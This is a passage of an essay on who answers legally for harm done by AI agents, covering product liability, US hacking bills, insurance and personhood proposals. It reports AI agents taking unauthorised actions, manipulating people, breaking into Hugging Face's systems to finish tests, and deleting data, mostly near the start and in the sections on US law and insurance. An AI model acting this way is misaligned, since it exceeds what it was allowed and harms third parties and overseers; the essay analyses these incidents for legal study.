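Anthropic changed its emphasis accordingly in its September assessment, saying that production models had taken harmful actions over long periods and that this had included "biased reasoning". It called the behaviour more severe than anything it had previously reported, though not "a new kind of misalignment". The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* adds that Anthropic doesn't know exactly what causes the biased reasoning, but says that newer models show less of it and that further training can reduce it. Each of these incidents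 involved a single agent that made no attempt at concealment, so they were much less elaborate than the attack on Hugging Face.

The word "misconfigured" does not fit a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there as well. Hindustan Times reports that the institute recorded 19 actions by AI models that involved manipulating people, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Correcting the settings would not have been a remedy, because nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

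A company that calls an incident a misconfiguration can still accept responsibility for it. Anthropic said that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", whereas Amazon blamed a user for the AWS interruption. But the label also protects the product's reputation, because a customer who hears that a test environment was badly set up will assume that the model is safe in a good one, even though the customer's own systems may also have open connections.

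## Who answers for harm that nobody intended

A court that hears a claim for damages over an AI incident has to decide who bears the loss, even if it is the victim, whereas an engineer investigating the incident can leave the cause open. Few laws deal specifically with AI agents, so lawyers compare them with things that existing law covers, mainly tools, products and employees, and the comparison they choose can decide the case.

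Suppose a small photography shop buys an AI agent from a large developer and asks it to free up storage space. A customer's home computer is still linked to the shop's system from when she sent in pictures for printing. The agent follows the link and deletes ten years of her family photographs, and a specialist charges her €2,000 to recover them. Nobody at the shop or the developer wanted or expected this.

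If the agent is a tool, like a gardener's hedge trimmer, the shop answers for using it carelessly. If it is a product, like a trimmer whose blade flies off, the developer answers for the defect. If it is like an employee, the shop answers for what it does wrong at work, even if the shop hired and supervised it with great care.

| Comparison | Who might owe her €2,000 | What she has to show | The best defence |
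|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The shop | The shop used the agent carelessly | It followed the instructions and set sensible permissions |
| Product | The developer | The agent was less safe than people may reasonably expect | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Employee | The shop | The agent did something wrong in the course of its work | The deletion had nothing to do with its task |

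A careful shop owes nothing if the agent is treated as a tool, but the full amount if it is treated like an employee. The developer is at risk only if the agent is treated as a product. The employee comparison is hard to apply because an employer is normally liable only for what an employee did wrong, and courts judge that by what a reasonable person would have done. It isn't obvious what a reasonable AI agent would have done, or whether the question makes sense.

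American law mostly avoids the question. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an "agent" who legally acts on another's behalf. The firm thinks this hurts companies, because they can't claim that their software went off on "a frolic of its own", as employers sometimes say of employees. That is true, but treating software as a tool can also help a company. A careful employer may still have to pay for a clerk's mistake, while a careful user of a tool often doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes.

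In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software had acted as the employer's agent. Because the alleged agent is the company rather than its software, the court doesn't have to decide whether a program can represent anyone.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page saying that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer, bought two full-price tickets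 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the application.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's interpretation, though people often report it as Air Canada's own argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

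The airline would have struggled to avoid liability under any of the comparisons. Companies are generally responsible for what their ticket clerks tell customers, so treating the chatbot as a representative wouldn't have helped. Rivers also rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. Meta made an argument similar to the airline's in March 2026 about the engineer who acted on its agent's wrong answer.

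The decision is well known but narrow. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and still got a rare wrong answer might have won. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not have involved a trained model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

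### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has chosen the product comparison, at least for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), adds software to the list of products. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive's explanatory paragraphs confirm that software includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or over the internet.

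Under the directive, the maker of a defective product has to compensate the people it injures even if the maker was careful. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large, rather than any one customer, may expect. They must also consider foreseeable use of the product, including lapses of concentration. If a car like the one in Tempe were on sale in Europe, its maker couldn't reduce the compensation it owed a victim's family by pointing out that the driver had been looking at her phone.

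A product that keeps learning creates an obvious difficulty, because it may be safe on the day of sale and dangerous a year later. The directive deals with this in several ways:

- In judging whether a product is defective, courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after its release. According to the explanatory paragraphs, a maker that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.
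- The maker of an ordinary product can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software that is still under its control, for instance because it can send out updates.
- If learning changes a product substantially, the changed version counts as newly released. An agent from before December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules later, if it changed enough.

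Makers keep their most contentious defence, which lets them escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't good enough for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so a developer that can still update its agent has to keep up with research. After the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could know that agents sometimes break into other companies' systems to finish a task. But it could still use the defence for a kind of failure nobody had seen before. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product.

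The directive also helps victims with evidence. If the customer of the photography shop can show that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the model works. The developer may then try to prove otherwise. In the Horizon cases, English courts applied almost the opposite presumption.

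The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work, such as her photographs. She would have no claim for them if she had used them in her business, even occasionally. If she had a free backup, she would have no financial loss to claim for.

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It apparently wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets, the false Robodebt demands, the database that Alexey Grigorev's coding agent destroyed, or the intrusion at Hugging Face. Victims of such harms have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

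It is also unclear how much safety people are entitled to expect from a model. If the hypothetical system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy missed a patient's cancer, the patient could argue that a product that overlooks cancer is unsafe. The maker could answer that the system does better than doctors and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. Disclosing the error rate wouldn't settle the dispute, because under the directive a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Courts will have to work out a standard case by case.

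### American law and the problem of intent

The United States had no federal law on liability for AI agents in late 2026. The Trump administration preferred lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks both took this position. Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, who had compared agents with tools, also said it wasn't the time for new laws.

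This policy can work only if existing law covers the harm, and it may not cover hacking by an agent. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents planned the access in detail, but an agent can't be prosecuted. OpenAI can be a defendant, but none of its staff seem to have planned the access. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Stanciuc relays law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

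Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law. In a civil case, a victim can argue that the company was negligent, which doesn't require intent. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, describes a panel at which the former FTC official Aaron Rieke said that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model. He said a negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. On the facts OpenAI published, a victim of the July attack could argue that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, since it restarted its tests on 7 July after agents had taken over one of its services.

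On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would replace intent with a lower standard. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. In a case like the July attack, knowledge would be easy to prove because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

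The bill covers only hacking, so it probably wouldn't apply to the AWS interruption, where Kiro reportedly used an engineer's existing permissions to delete an environment.

In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Hawley asked why parents can sue over a defective toy car but not over AI, according to *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

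Some invented numbers show why reasonable care matters so much. Suppose that a developer installs every reasonable safeguard, and its agent still causes 20 accidents a year that cost strangers $50,000 each. The developer earns $600,000 a year from the agent. If it is liable only for carelessness, it keeps the $600,000 and the strangers lose $1 million. If it is liable regardless of care, its annual result is

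600,000 − (20 × 50,000) = −$400,000,

so it has a reason to improve the agent or withdraw it. Withdrawing it isn't necessarily good for everyone, because the agent may be worth far more to its users than the developer earns from it. In that case the developer could raise its price to cover the accidents, and the users would pay for them instead of the strangers.

Opponents think such laws would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools while the country lost its lead. This is a real drawback, though it has to be weighed against the harm from accidents. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley-Murphy bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. The comparison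 works when a criminal orders an agent to hack a bank, but not when an agent hacks a bank because somebody asked it to collect some data, since the user then intended no crime and the product itself chose an illegal way to do the task.

The Hawley-Murphy bill was still pending in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on the safety of advanced models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president can veto what they pass. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster.

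Some states and campaigners are already suing AI companies. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair-competition laws, arguing that companies can't escape the consequences of unsafe conduct by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the case. A federal court in Florida has also allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to proceed. That ruling only lets the case continue, but it shows that American judges may accept the comparison between AI and products without waiting for Congress.

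### Contracts and insurance

Even when the law holds one party liable, a contract can pass the cost to another. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. These terms don't bind the woman who lost her photographs, because she never agreed to them, and the European directive doesn't let a contract limit what a maker owes an injured person. But if the shop pays her, the terms may prevent it from recovering a share of the money from the developer.

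This puts the cost on the party that can do least about it. The shop can limit the agent's permissions, but only the developer can change how the agent was trained. If customers pay for their own accidents, the developer saves nothing by preventing them, unless the accidents would drive away enough customers to hurt it financially. The developer could fairly reply that it can't see what access each shop grants. Making each party pay for what it controls would address both points, much as Bernard Montel suggested when he divided responsibility between model safety and permissions.

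FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some banks hold customers liable for unauthorised actions by an outside AI agent they have given access to an account. A senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible if a rogue agent transferred a consumer's money. She called the question "incredibly timely" but didn't say who should be responsible.

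Companies can insure against some of this, but most policies were not written with AI agents in mind. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, goes through the likely disputes. The victim of an attack is in the better position, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to their systems, whether a person or a program is responsible.

The company that ran the agent may have more trouble with insurance because, according to Stewarts, its own cyber policy won't automatically cover claims by other people the agent has harmed. Cover may depend on whether the policy includes "system failure" and whether the agent's act fits the policy's definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were working very well by some standards, and no server had crashed. The break-in was a failure under Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy, because OpenAI had asked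 only for test results. But an insurer will go by the wording of the policy, and Stewarts expects difficulty where an agent acted independently outside the operator's systems.

The company faces the opposite problem with another common clause, which excludes harm that the insured caused on purpose. The agents' attack was deliberate in that they planned it and persisted. Stewarts thinks policyholders should start from the position that intent is a state of a human mind, so an agent's plan doesn't count as its operator's intention. To be covered, the company would therefore want to say that its system failed and nobody meant any harm, which is close to the bug view. An insurer trying to avoid both kinds of payment would say that the system did what its training had made it good at.

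How an insurer counts incidents can matter even more. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million per event after the insured company pays the first $1 million. A swarm of agents then costs 40 businesses $500,000 each. If the insurer counts this as one event, the loss is $20 million and the insurer pays the maximum of $10 million. If it counts 40 events, each loss is below $1 million and it pays nothing. Harm from a swarm that shares one message board looks like a single event, but separate break-ins that result from the same habit are harder to classify.

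Some insurers are adding exclusions for anything involving AI. Stewarts warns companies not to accept broad exclusions, because so much ordinary business now involves AI that they could defeat almost any claim. The panel that Keith describes, by contrast, considered making insurance compulsory for catastrophic AI risks. The model would be the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on paying for nuclear accidents.

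### The responsibility gap

All these arguments assume that somebody ought to answer for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged that assumption in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. This includes being able to know how it would behave.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker of a lift determines how it works, and an operator who follows the manual knows what it will do.
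3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict, even in principle, everything it will do.
4. For behaviour of that kind, neither has enough control to be responsible.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.

So nobody can fairly answer for some harms. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

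The argument is valid as far as it goes, and in its third step Matthias anticipated a real feature of current AI, but it doesn't fit today's models exactly. He had in mind machines that keep learning in use, whereas the weights of most current models stay the same after release. A developer can therefore test the same model it will sell, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Testing has limits, as the poisoned-recipe experiment showed, but a developer who could have tested for a problem and didn't has chosen to give up control.

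The main reply is that someone can answer for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden knows that it may bite someone, though he can't predict whom. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a version of this reply by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis. He argues that a company is responsible for known kinds of failure even if it can't predict every output.

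Hilbert traces an AI failure to five kinds of human choice: what the system should optimise, how to train it, where to use it and with what permissions, what to ask of it, and how to monitor it afterwards. OpenAI made nearly all of these choices itself in the July attack. In the photographs case, the developer made the first two and the shop made some of the others. Hilbert's framework shows where to look for responsibility, but it doesn't determine how much each party bears.

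The reply works because the fourth step of Matthias's argument confuses predicting a particular event with predicting how often such events will happen. Suppose that a developer's tests show that one job in 50,000 ends with the agent breaking into somebody's system. If customers run a million jobs a month, the developer should expect about

1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20

break-ins every month. It can't say in advance which companies will suffer, but it can't honestly call the twentieth break-in a surprise.

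This reply doesn't apply to kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. Until Jan Betley's team published its results in 2025, a developer who trained a model on insecure code had little reason to expect the model to praise Nazis. The European defence for undiscoverable defects applies to such cases, so in effect it creates a small responsibility gap in law. The gap should close for each kind of failure once researchers have described it, but quite a few new kinds may appear as agents take on longer jobs.

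Another reply is that organisations can be responsible as groups. At OpenAI, different staff saw different warning signs before the July attack, so it may be hard to find one person who knew enough to deserve much blame. But the company as a whole had the information, and it is fair to expect a company to pass warnings to the people who can act on them. Christian List's argument that corporations can be responsible agents supports this view.

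Group responsibility is less useful where no single group had the information. The panel that Keith describes gave the example of an openly available model that several parties have modified. Each may have made a small, sensible change, and the harm may come from the combination. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, with organisations in place of individuals.

Matthias's argument also weakens the case for blame more than the case for compensation. It may be unfair to condemn a developer for harm nobody could have foreseen, but it can still be fair to make the developer pay. The developer profits from the system and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the victim has neither advantage. Under liability regardless of care, a court can make the developer compensate the woman who lost her photographs without first deciding that anybody behaved badly.

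### Making the agent a legal person

If no human or company can answer for an agent, the agent itself might. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes giving some AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, rather than a fact about what something is. An AI system could have the duty to pay damages without the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

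Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage, and its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. In some legal systems, a victim can therefore bring a case against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harmed someone, a court could take its money or "arrest" its software.

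For this to work, the agent needs what they call an address, meaning a stable way to identify it and make it bear consequences. A company has a registration and an office, and an agent might have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity. An address wouldn't be enough by itself, though, because agents, unlike ships, are easy to copy. If a court arrested one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the other 699 could carry on.

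Critics object that personhood would let companies escape liability. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson makes a related complaint that describing agents as if they were human is an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Legal personhood would shield them much more effectively. Suppose a developer registers its agent as a person, gives it $20,000, and sets it to work. The agent causes $2 million of damage. If the victim can sue only the agent, she recovers 1% of her loss, and the developer keeps whatever the agent earned before the accident. A ship is a better defendant because it is usually worth a lot of money.

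The proposal can answer part of this objection. Treating an agent as a legal person could add a defendant without removing the others, and a law could require every registered agent to hold enough money or insurance. Leibo and colleagues also focus mainly on systems whose owners don't exist or can't be found, and a victim of such a system may otherwise have nobody to sue. But if companies could escape liability whenever their agents appeared to have no owner, some would make their ownership hard to trace.

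Legal personhood for AI would have made little difference in the cases where courts and investigators had to look for someone responsible, because Air Canada owned its chatbot and OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. For agents that might one day keep running after their owners are gone, a simpler rule than personhood would be to bar any agent from holding money or renting servers unless a named person or company has agreed in advance to pay for the harm it causes.
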